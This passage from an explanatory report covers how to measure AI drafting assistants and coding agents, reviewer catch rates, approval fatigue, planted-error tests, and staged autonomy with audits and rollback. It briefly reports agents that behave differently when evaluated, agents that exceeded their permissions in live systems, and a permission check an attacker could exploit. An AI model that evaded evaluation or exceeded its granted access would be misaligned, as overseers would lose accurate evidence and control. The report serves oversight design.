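messages, where *s* is the standard deviation of the reply times, a measure of how far they spread around their average. If *s* is three minutes, a difference of half a minute requires about 565 messages in each half, or a little over a week of mail. A difference of six seconds would require about 28 weeks, which is rarely worth the trouble. The estimate assumes that messages are unrelated, so the managers should allow more time if an outage produces many similar replies.

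They should also decide beforehand how to handle interruptions, because a reply left open over lunch can distort an average. The Dutch researchers dropped messages with more than ten minutes of reading time or six minutes of writing time, and each limit removed about 4 per cent of messages. In an inbox where replies take four minutes to write on average, a six-minute limit would remove many of the hardest messages.

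### A trial where drafts saved a lot

Random assignment can also show large benefits. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested an agent for Microsoft Entra, which controls who can sign in to a company's systems. The agent suggests changes to the sign-in rules, and a person decides whether to accept them. The researchers recruited 162 freelancers, most with more than three years' experience, and gave 79 of them, chosen at random, access to the agent's suggestions. They report that the agent made people 43 per cent faster and 48 per cent more accurate.

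Measured total time fell from about 62 to 40 minutes, or 35 per cent. People without the agent also made more mistakes, and some may have given up early on hard tasks, so the researchers estimated how long they would have needed to match the other group's accuracy. This raised the estimated time saving to 43 per cent. The adjustment is reasonable, but the 35 per cent is the better figure for managers planning staff hours.

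All three researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the agent. The freelancers worked in a simulated company where a wrong rule could not lock anyone out, and they earned more for being both fast and accurate. A language model graded one of the four tasks. These are good reasons for an outside replication, although with random assignment, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

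The time balance helps explain the contrast with the hospitals. On the task of finding missing security rules, people without the agent had an F1 score of 0.15, and the agent's suggestions raised it to 0.46. Finding the answer was the hard part, and a suggestion removed much of that work. Physicians in San Diego usually knew what they wanted to tell the patient and wrote it in about a minute, so a draft could save them little time. In the support inbox, drafts are more likely to save time on questions that staff would have to search the help pages to answer than on those they can answer from memory.

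### What newer models have changed

GPT-4 wrote the drafts at Stanford, San Diego, Colorado and the Dutch hospital, and later models write better ones. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, took 51 messages that patients had sent to the Mayo Clinic between January and March 2026. Six clinicians rated Epic's own drafts alongside those of two systems that the clinic runs itself, without knowing which was which:

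| Source of the draft | Overall quality (1 to 5) | Editing needed (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| Clinic's system with GPT-4.1 | 4.27 | 1.46 |
| Clinic's system with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.39 | 1.41 |

The clinicians thought about 70 per cent of the drafts from the clinic's systems needed no editing, compared with 28 per cent of Epic's. The gap may be due as much to the information available as to the models, because the clinic's systems could search the whole hospital record and a separate radiotherapy database, while Epic's worked from selected details. Cao and colleagues also left out messages that depended on attached images or on earlier conversations the models could not access, though such messages are common in a live inbox.

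In the blind ratings, the clinicians agreed fairly well about which drafts were empathetic, with an average weighted kappa of 0.61, but poorly about which were correct, at 0.25. If raters can't agree on correctness, a high average rating is little assurance that the facts are right. For support drafts, the managers would do better to have raters check each factual claim against the help pages than to ask for an overall rating.

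Nobody timed the Mayo clinicians, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to everyday inbox work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025, most of them on simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, use was low, editing was nearly universal, replies were longer and time savings were inconsistent. An earlier review, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), includes a live study by Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians used only 2.6 per cent of drafts unchanged or nearly unchanged.

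Use of drafts can rise without a new model. In New York, it rose from 12 to 20 per cent as the team refined the instructions. In Afshar and colleagues' study, it rose from 17.5 per cent overall to 35.8 per cent in a later period, but they had added 17 nurses by then, and nurses sometimes find drafts more useful than physicians do. The better ratings at Mayo are a good reason to run a new trial of drafts, even at a hospital whose first attempt failed.

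### Why people may like drafts that save no time

Clinicians at Stanford reported less strain, although the logs showed no time saved. On a questionnaire about how demanding they found the work, their average task load score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their work exhaustion also fell. One explanation is that a draft spares people the effort of starting from a blank page and finding a kind tone, even if reading and correcting it takes just as long. A physician in San Diego wrote that the empathetic tone "makes me feel better sending it".

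People seem to distinguish between reducing mental effort and saving time. In a survey of 40 primary care clinicians by Yan and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues summarise, 72 per cent thought drafts could reduce mental effort, but only 41 per cent thought they could reduce time in the inbox.

There are still reasons to doubt the Stanford figures. The average clinician used about nine drafts in five weeks, which seems too few to lower anyone's workload by 14 points. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and they may have been the most enthusiastic users. The study had no comparison group, so a quieter summer or the novelty of the tool could have produced the same drop. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, eight surgical staff who used AI summaries of patients' records reported no significant change in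 mental demand. Eight people are too few to rule out an effect, but one pointed out that proofreading the AI's text was a new step.

Some people may also believe that drafts save time whether or not they do. Before the Stanford trial, clinicians expected drafts to save time, and they were about as convinced afterwards, even though the average reply had taken 12 seconds longer. In Colorado, 11 of 12 nurses and 20 of 43 clinicians agreed that they could reply more quickly, but English and colleagues did not measure how long replies took.

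The support team can separate these explanations by giving each staff member drafts in randomly chosen weeks and asking about effort at the end of every week. If strain falls only in the weeks with drafts, the company has a good reason to keep them even at a use rate of 25 per cent, where they save no time. But the managers should write reduced strain on the dated page as a possible benefit before the trial, because after a disappointing result they could easily decide that saving time was never the goal.

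### Errors that go out, and what customers get

The figures for use, editing and time would look excellent if staff approved every draft without reading it, so the managers also need to know how many mistakes remain in the replies customers receive. A reviewer can check a random sample of replies without knowing which had come with a draft. At a use rate of 58 per cent, the drafts save 660 minutes a week. An ordinary mistake takes 20 minutes to fix, so 33 more faulty replies a week would cancel the saving.

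The worst mistakes can be easy to miss because the text reads well. In another study that Hu and colleagues review, Shan Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7 per cent of its drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. In a milder case from Colorado, a patient offered to send a gift basket, and the assistant drafted a gracious refusal saying that professionals "cannot accept personal gifts". English and colleagues point out that the American Medical Association's code of ethics allows gifts in limited circumstances. A reviewer who didn't know the code would probably have found nothing to correct.

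Code raises the same problem. An agent's pull request is a draft until a maintainer merges it, so the merge rate is a kind of use rate. It is weak evidence of quality where people merge changes quickly and without comment, as many operators did in *Merged, Not Measured*. A team can learn more by counting how many merged changes people revert, or undo, over the next few months. Suppose two agents each propose 100 changes. Maintainers merge 80 of the first agent's changes and later revert 14. They merge 70 of the second agent's changes and later revert 2. The first agent has the higher merge rate, but the second leaves more working changes (68 compared with 66) and far fewer failures for its users to clean up.

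The best measure of whether a draft helped a customer is whether they have to write again about the same problem. The medical studies mostly relied on opinions. In a survey by Cavalier and colleagues, described by Hu and colleagues, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee preferred AI drafts that physicians had lightly edited to replies that physicians had written themselves, but were slightly less satisfied when told about the AI. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, the replies that satisfied lay readers were not always those clinicians rated most informative. Similarly, a customer can be happy with a warm, detailed reply and later find that the fix doesn't work.

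Drafts tend to produce longer replies, which could make customers less likely to write again, by answering their next question in advance, or more likely, by making the one instruction that matters harder to find. Because a random half of messages get no draft, the team can find out by comparing how many customers in each half write back within a week. At a use rate of 58 per cent, drafts save about 40 seconds a message. If they caused one more customer in six to write again, and each second reply took four minutes, the extra replies would take up all the time saved.

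## Keeping reviewers' trust in line with the record

Once drafting moves to approve-each, the support team's software logs every draft that staff approve, change or reject. The log doesn't show whether staff read a draft before approving it. Someone who reads 200 drafts carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as someone who clicks "approve" 200 times without reading. If the log shows few corrections after a month, the managers may conclude that staff can stop reading every draft, even if the drafts were never properly checked.

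The share of drafts that reviewers correct depends on two numbers that the log doesn't contain:

share corrected = *p* × *d*

The share of drafts that staff correct is *p* × *d*, where *p* is the share that are faulty and *d* is the catch rate, as in the calculation of the pass marks. A correction rate of 1.6 per cent could mean that 2 per cent of drafts are faulty and staff notice 80 per cent of the faults, or that 16 per cent are faulty and staff notice only 10 per cent.

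### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Calibrated trust, or reliance that matches performance, keeps both low. To measure either, someone other than the reviewer has to establish which outputs were right. Suppose a second person checks the facts and promises in all 1,000 of a week's drafts and compares her findings with the log:

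| | Approved as they stood | Facts or promises changed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts (40) | 8 | 32 |
| Sound drafts (960) | 912 | 48 |

The reviewers approved eight of the 40 faulty drafts, so their over-reliance is 20 per cent and their catch rate is 80 per cent. They needlessly changed 48 of the 960 sound drafts, so their under-reliance is 5 per cent. Without the second check, the managers would see 80 changed drafts and might think the assistant made twice as many errors as it did.

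The same reviewer can approve bad drafts and reject good ones. Someone who approved half of the drafts at random would approve about half of the bad ones and reject about half of the good ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured the two errors separately among people at the United States Military Academy and in the general public who received advice from an AI system. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. Some of them may have been confident in a different answer, so this figure doesn't show how many distrusted the AI.

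### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Records of everyday use rarely include the right answers, so they are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and those who had reached 750 did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions.

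These percentages have different units. A turn is a stretch of the agent's work within a session that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of the same product, reports that a typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent, users who interrupted 5 per cent of turns would interrupt about 19 per cent of four-turn sessions at least once, and users who interrupted 9 per cent of turns would interrupt about 31 per cent.

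Anthropic interprets the pattern as users learning to supervise well. In its view, new users have little reason to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Among the company's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people learning when to leave the agent alone, although Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

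The other interpretation is that people get tired of being asked. Researchers call this approval fatigue, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act automatically, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic leaned towards this explanation in August 2026, when its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts and suggested that many click through by reflex. The company was then promoting an automated check to replace those prompts.

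The usage data can't settle the matter. An interruption isn't necessarily a caught error. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When people stop approving each action, they interrupt the agent where they would once have rejected a prompt, so the interruption rate can rise without anyone watching more closely. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, or may give the agent harder tasks.

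Most importantly, nobody measured how many known errors the users caught. The same two percentages could come from experienced users who caught most of the agent's serious mistakes or from ones who caught hardly any. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A support team can't test its replies this way.

### How often reviewers miss errors

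Researchers have to show people known errors to find out how many they catch. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each tester's session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The company's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, six more than the automated check alone.

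Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. The results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many harmless ones the automated check would have blocked. Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that the automated check is the better solution, but points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

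People also miss errors when they have a whole task to think about. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects, even though the instructions warned them that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

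Participants' confidence ratings would have done little to reveal missed defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they succeeded, so a team that judged diligence by clicks and keystrokes could easily penalise its most careful readers.

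Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many silent defects people resolved, but skill at the task did. Beginners in Python resolved 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Anthropic likewise found that Claude Code sessions succeeded more often when the user seemed to know the subject. A model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and correcting Claude counted as a sign of expertise, so the two ratings aren't entirely separate. Still, both studies suggest that the support team's best reviewers will be people who know the products well, whether or not they have used the assistant for long.

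A plausible account of how an agent reached its answer can also make reviewers less careful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants had the agent calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

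In the second study, participants judged answers the agent had already produced. They caught 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. A support draft that lists the help pages the assistant consulted could reassure staff in the same way, even if the assistant had misread one of them.

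### Giving up after a visible mistake

People can also abandon a good system too quickly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), they and later Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that people relied less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even when it outperformed human judgement. Suggested reasons are that people initially expect an algorithm to be nearly perfect and that they doubt it can learn from its mistakes.

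Later studies have found more mixed results. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews research in which people sometimes avoid algorithms and sometimes prefer them, depending on the context. Aversion is often stronger among experts in the subject, so the experienced staff who are best at catching the assistant's errors may also be the first to want to stop using it.

One bad reply is a weak reason to stop using the drafts in the support inbox. If 4 per cent of drafts are faulty and staff catch 80 per cent of the faults, eight faulty replies reach customers every week, so managers learn nothing new about the error rate from a complaint about one of them. At a use rate of 58 per cent, those eight replies would reduce the weekly saving from 660 minutes to 500, so turning the drafts off for a month after one complaint would lose more than 30 hours. A violation, such as promising a refund,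 is different because the pass mark for violations is zero.

Dietvorst and his colleagues later found a partial remedy. The title of their 2018 paper, listed in *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), says that people will use imperfect algorithms "if they can (even slightly) modify them". Support staff have that control at approve-each, where they can edit any draft. They lose much of it at spot-checked, so complaints about the assistant could increase after the move even if its work is no worse.

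A visible mistake may also make people read more carefully, but perhaps not for long. In some of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after such a failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the study's overall total implies one more catch than the two counts include. If the pattern holds, an occasional embarrassing error will do very little to keep a support team's reviewers alert.

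### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The managers can now test their assumed catch rate of 80 per cent by planting errors, which means putting known mistakes into some of the drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct. Suppose they plant 20 in a week and staff catch 16, so *d* is 0.8. In the same week, staff correct genuine errors in 32 of the assistant's 1,000 drafts, or 3.2 per cent. The estimated share of faulty drafts is then

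*p* = 3.2% / 0.8 = 4%

The next table shows what happens if staff become less attentive and the managers don't repeat the test:

| | Faulty drafts | Staff correct | Reach customers | Error rate if managers still assume *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive staff (*d* = 0.8) | 40 | 32 | 8 | 4% |
| Inattentive staff (*d* = 0.4) | 40 | 16 | 24 | 2% |
| Inattentive staff and a worse assistant | 80 | 32 | 48 | 4% |

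In the second row, corrections halve, so the assistant appears to have improved, but it makes as many mistakes as before and three times as many reach customers. In the third, the assistant makes twice as many mistakes, but the log looks the same as when staff were attentive. The managers would estimate its error rate at 4 per cent and promote it, although its true rate is 8 per cent, above the pass mark of 6.25 per cent.

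Twenty planted errors are enough to detect a collapse in attention. If the true catch rate were still 80 per cent, staff would catch eight or fewer of the 20 about once in 10,000 tests. But 20 errors are too few to measure the rate precisely. If staff catch 16, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent, which puts the share of faulty drafts between 3.5 and 5.5 per cent even before allowing for chance in the 32 genuine corrections. Estimating the catch rate to within about ten percentage points takes about 60 planted errors, or three weeks at 20 a week.

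The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved 75 per cent of the silent defects in one programming task and 8 per cent in another. If the managers plant only absurd prices while the assistant's real errors are outdated refund rules, they will overestimate how many real errors reviewers catch. They can copy realistic mistakes from the faulty drafts in the silent trial.

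No planted error should ever reach a customer. The safest way to ensure this is to change only what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did. Approving the dangerous command in its test ran nothing dangerous, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The support team's software can work the same way:

1. It picks a draft for a non-urgent message, stores the original, and shows the reviewer a copy with one fact changed.
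2. It marks the copy with a hidden tag, and the mail server refuses to send anything that carries the tag, including an edited version.
3. When the reviewer approves or corrects the copy, the software records her decision, tells her about the planted error and shows her the original draft.
4. She reviews the original as usual, and only that reply can go out.
5. At the end of the day, someone with the list of planted errors checks that none has left the company.

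The block belongs in the mail server because an instruction to the assistant or a note to staff could fail. The company should also space out the planted errors. A reviewer who has just learned that she missed one will probably read the next few drafts more carefully, so planting another right afterwards would make the catch rate look too high. Staff should know that the company plants errors, but not when.

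Sorting needs its own test, because putting a false "not urgent" mark on a live outage report could delay help. The managers can use copies of old urgent messages under invented names. The catch rate matters even more here. If staff correct one missed urgent message a week, a catch rate of 80 per cent implies 1.25 misses a week in total, which is within the pass mark of about two, while a rate of 40 per cent implies 2.5, which is too many to pass.

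### Remedies for inattentive review

If the catch rate is low, the managers can try several remedies, but there is little evidence for most of them. Feedback has the most direct evidence. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may account for some or all of the gain. Participants' confidence hardly changed, which suggests that they hadn't become better at judging when they might be wrong. Planted errors provide the same kind of feedback with little extra effort, so feedback is a sensible remedy to try first.

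Another remedy is to have reviewers answer before they see the assistant's answer. Researchers call designs like this, which make people think for themselves, cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think*, a study cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), found that they can reduce over-reliance. Answering first suits sorting, where the reviewer only has to click "urgent" or "not urgent". At five seconds a message, this takes about 83 minutes a week, which would be worth the time if it prevented one missed urgent message every seven weeks. It doesn't suit drafting, because a reviewer who writes her own reply first no longer needs the draft. She could instead briefly note what the customer should be told before she reads the draft.

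In a blind second review, another person reads the same draft without seeing the first reviewer's decision. This catches some errors the first reviewer missed and gives an estimate of her catch rate. Suppose two people each read all 1,000 drafts. The first finds 32 errors, the second finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 30, so her catch rate is about 80 per cent, and the total number of errors is about 32 / 0.8 = 40. This assumes that the two miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everyone, both will miss them and the estimate of the total will be too low. The second reading also takes 1,000 minutes a week, but it catches only six errors that the first reviewer missed, which saves 120 minutes. It makes more sense to save second reviews for messages where a mistake could do serious harm.

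Only indirect evidence supports rotating reviewers so that nobody approves drafts for hours. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's test is a reason to keep review sessions short, but the company didn't test whether a break or a change of task restores attention. The support team can find out by comparing the catch rate for planted errors in the first and last half-hour of a shift.

*Beyond Predictions* (2025) cites studies in which people trusted an AI system more after seeing that its accuracy was high. Showing reviewers the assistant's accuracy might therefore help those who reject good drafts, but a banner reading "96 per cent correct" could persuade others to stop reading the drafts. A more useful display would show where the assistant goes wrong. If most of its recent errors concerned refunds, for example, staff would know to read drafts about refunds closely.

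A better display doesn't necessarily improve reviewers' decisions. For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the requirements and assumptions that had worked best in the second. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. If the researchers had measured only speed and confidence, the new display would have looked like a clear success.

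The managers can also ask for fewer approvals and save them for decisions that most need a person's judgment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out a single action. A plan may give people more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. But a support team that has spent the morning approving password-reset instructions may well have little attention left for the one draft that gets a customer's contract wrong.

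## Extending autonomy, auditing it and taking it back

Suppose the assistant has passed its trial for drafting but not for sorting. About 4 per cent of its drafts are faulty, below the limit of 6.25 per cent, and it has committed no violations. It still misses five urgent messages a week, so sorting stays at approve-each. The managers can let it send some replies that nobody has read once they have chosen which ones and decided what would make them withdraw that permission.

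### Starting with work that is easy to undo

About 200 of the 1,000 messages a week are how-to questions that a help page answers, such as where to download an invoice. Staff judged 400 draft answers to such questions and found four (1 per cent) faulty. A wrong answer to a how-to question wastes some of the customer's time, but a second email corrects it. A wrong answer to a customer who has lost data could lead her to overwrite the only copy. It makes sense to start with the how-to questions, even though the drafts as a whole have passed.

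The managers record the decision before the first reply goes out:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work released | Replies to how-to questions, about 200 a week |
| Change of level | From approve-each to spot-checked |
| New permission | Send replies to how-to questions, and no others |
| Configuration | Version 2.1 of the vendor's model, fourth version of the instructions |
| Evidence | Four faulty drafts in 400, no violations, and a measured catch rate of 80% |
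| Approved by | The head of customer support, by name |
| Checks | A random quarter of the replies, held back until someone has read them |
| Return to approve-each | Any violation, a sixth faulty reply in a batch of 200 checked, or any untested change to the configuration |
| Next review | In three months |

At first the team saves only about two hours a week. About 150 replies a week go out without review, which saves 150 minutes of checking, but fixing the 1.2 faulty replies that reviewers would have caught takes 24 minutes.

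The drafting job didn't include sending, so permission to send deserves as much thought as the new level of autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats as a promotion any change that lets an agent do something consequential it could not do before, including a higher limit on an action it already takes. It also recommends that after an agent succeeds in a test environment, its first real actions have small, closely monitored effects that are reversible if possible.

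Somebody also has to decide which messages are how-to questions. If the assistant decides alone, it may treat "How do I get my files back?" as a how-to question and send a link to a customer who has just lost a year's work. Sorting is still at approve-each, so a person already checks whether each message is urgent and can confirm its category at the same time.

Díaz and colleagues describe an invented software team that lets its agent apply routine updates to third-party code without approval, because automatic tests and a security scanner catch most problems. For ordinary features, the agent works alone but must ask about anything the specification leaves unclear, and a person reviews the evidence at the end. Changes to authentication, the code that controls who can log in, need a plan approved by a person and a review of each step. After three months, the updates have caused no incidents,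 but two authentication changes have raised serious questions, so the team loosens its rules for updates and keeps those for authentication. A real team would also need to count the updates, since three months without an incident is much stronger evidence after 500 updates than after five.

Official advice on AI agents also favours starting small. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Its conclusion, which ASIS International quotes, recommends deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low‑risk tasks", and assessing them continuously. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced the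 guidance on 1 May. Followed strictly, the guidance would rule out unsupervised replies to any message that contains sensitive personal details, even in a category where the assistant makes very few mistakes. NDTV Profit reports that India's cyber security agency raised a similar concern in October, warning that some agents had exceeded their permissions in live systems.

### Who may raise or lower a level

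Larsen and Moghaddam let software lower an autonomy level but allow only a person to raise it, and two other frameworks have similar rules. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires evidence of competence at a skill and a recorded decision by a person before an agent is promoted at that skill, but the system demotes the skill automatically when quality falls. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, lets any team member demote an AI system without formal approval.

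The rule is lopsided because the two mistakes have different consequences. If the managers needlessly return the how-to questions to approve-each for four weeks, the team loses about eight hours. If they leave a failing assistant in place, customers bear part of the harm, and nobody may notice for some time.

Some systems also promote agents automatically. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults in Microsoft's cloud network and are promoted and demoted automatically. A company with hundreds of kinds of fault might reasonably prefer this, because a manager who has to approve hundreds of promotions will probably stop reading the evidence. However, the promotions depend partly on how often people override the agent, so an agent could be promoted because its reviewers were inattentive. A manager who has to approve each promotion can at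 least ask for the catch rate first.

A minimum period at each level is a useful safeguard, but it can't replace a minimum number of cases. *HAIF* recommends at least three, five and eight work cycles before successive promotions. If a cycle is a week, eight cycles would cover 1,600 how-to questions but only 40 messages of a kind that arrives five times a week.

An assistant whose results are close to a limit could also move up and down every few weeks, which would confuse the staff. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests imposing a cool-down period after a demotion, or requiring a better result to regain a level than to keep it. Before restoring the assistant's level, the managers could require four weeks at approve-each and a fresh batch of 200 drafts with no more than three faulty.

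A demotion also has to take effect immediately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an invented company whose agent sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The software checks the agent's permissions at startup and relies on that result from then on. An attacker who compromises a connected component can therefore use account functions that should require a fresh check each time. With the same design, the support assistant could keep sending replies after the managers had withdrawn its permission.

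Taking autonomy back also requires enough staff. Answering 1,000 messages a week by hand, at four minutes each, takes about 67 hours, so a company that has cut its support team may be unable to go back to that. *HAIF* calls for immediate demotion when a team no longer has enough capacity to check the work. This is sensible, but the lower level usually needs more checking, so the team may have to switch the assistant off for some messages and let customers wait longer. Larsen and Moghaddam recommend a rollback drill before a company extends an agent to a second department. The support team could hold one by answering every message without the assistant for a day.

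### Random audits in place of corrections

At approve-each, staff corrections are evidence of how good the drafts are. Once the assistant sends replies alone, the corrections stop, and the log looks the same whether the replies are good or bad. Complaints are a poor substitute because a customer who gets a wrong answer may give up without complaining. The company therefore needs an audit sample, a random selection of work that a person checks after the assistant has acted alone. At spot-checked, the random quarter of replies that the software holds back serves the same purpose, and staff can correct those replies before they go out.

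How long an error stays hidden depends on the share of messages audited (*a*), the share that are wrong (*p*) and the catch rate (*d*). Each message has a chance of *a* × *p* × *d* of being an error that the audit finds, so the average wait for the first one is

1 / (*a* × *p* × *d*) messages

Suppose the assistant eventually answers all 1,000 messages a week alone, 1 per cent of its replies are wrong, and the team audits 5 per cent with a catch rate of 0.8. The average wait is 1 / (0.05 × 0.01 × 0.8) = 2,500 messages, or two and a half weeks. By then, about 25 faulty replies have reached customers. Auditing more shortens the wait in proportion:

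| Share audited | Staff time a week | Average wait for the first error found | Faulty replies sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 minutes | 2,500 messages, or two and a half weeks | 25 |
| 10% | 100 minutes | 1,250 messages, or about six working days | 12 or 13 |
| 20% | 200 minutes | 625 messages, or about three working days | 6 |
| 100% | 1,000 minutes | 125 messages, or less than a day | 1 |

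These are averages, and the wait can be much longer. With 5 per cent audited, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the team finds nothing for seven and a half weeks.

In every row, the team reads an average of 125 replies before it finds an error, so the number it reads each week matters more than the percentage. A 5 per cent audit of the how-to questions would cover only 10 replies a week and take an average of 12.5 weeks to find the first error. Holding back a quarter would cover 50 a week and bring the wait back to 2.5 weeks. Small, cautious releases need a higher audit rate than large ones, and the managers can lower it as they release more work.

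The managers expected the assistant to get 1 per cent of replies wrong, so finding one error is no reason to demote it. The release record therefore sets the limit at six errors in a batch of 200. An assistant that still gets 1 per cent wrong has less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching that limit, while one whose error rate has risen to 6.25 per cent would reach it more than nine times in ten. If the error rate jumped to 10 per cent, staff would find about four faulty replies a week and reach the limit in about a week and a half.

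Missed urgent messages are much harder to find this way. Suppose the assistant later passes the sorting trial, then misses two urgent messages a week and leaves about 900 messages unflagged. If staff audit 5 per cent of those, or 45 a week, they would find a miss about once every twelve and a half weeks. They can find misses sooner by checking more heavily where misses are likely, as in the sorting trial. If four-fifths of the misses are among 100 unflagged complaints, and staff spend 40 of the 45 checks on those, they find a miss about every two weeks with the same number of checks.

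The drawback is that staff then check only five of the 800 routine questions. If a software update made the assistant start missing outages described in routine questions, this audit would be one-eighth as likely as the even audit to find each missed outage. The managers could move some checks back to routine questions after any change, when they know least about where the new mistakes will be.

The software should choose the audit sample after the assistant has finished its work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, and an assistant can't adjust its behaviour for a check the software hasn't selected yet.

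The assistant's own success can also distort later evidence. El Arab and colleagues describe work by Kim and colleagues on medical models whose warnings lead doctors to intervene and prevent the harm, so a useful model can appear to be getting worse. If the assistant flags an outage and an engineer fixes it in ten minutes, someone who judges urgency by what happened later may count the flag as a false alarm. Auditors should judge each message by what the customer wrote. The team can also answer a few randomly chosen messages without the assistant, which provides a fresh comparison and keeps the staff in practice.

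Overall error rates can also hide a decline. In another study that El Arab and colleagues review, Kore and colleagues found clinically meaningful changes in the data without an obvious fall in average performance. This is another reason to count errors separately for each kind of message.

### What happened in a cloud network and a prescription service

A company extended the autonomy of Malik's network agents in stages during live use. The agents first suggest repairs, then make them with approval, then make them alone with review afterwards, and finally repair approved kinds of fault without human involvement. If failures of one kind pass a threshold, the agents drop to a lower level of autonomy for that kind only. If failures rise everywhere, the whole system can return to giving advice. Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90 per cent of well-understood faults alone, in minutes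 rather than the hours people took. They made unnecessary repairs in less than 5 per cent of cases, and none of these repairs affected customers.

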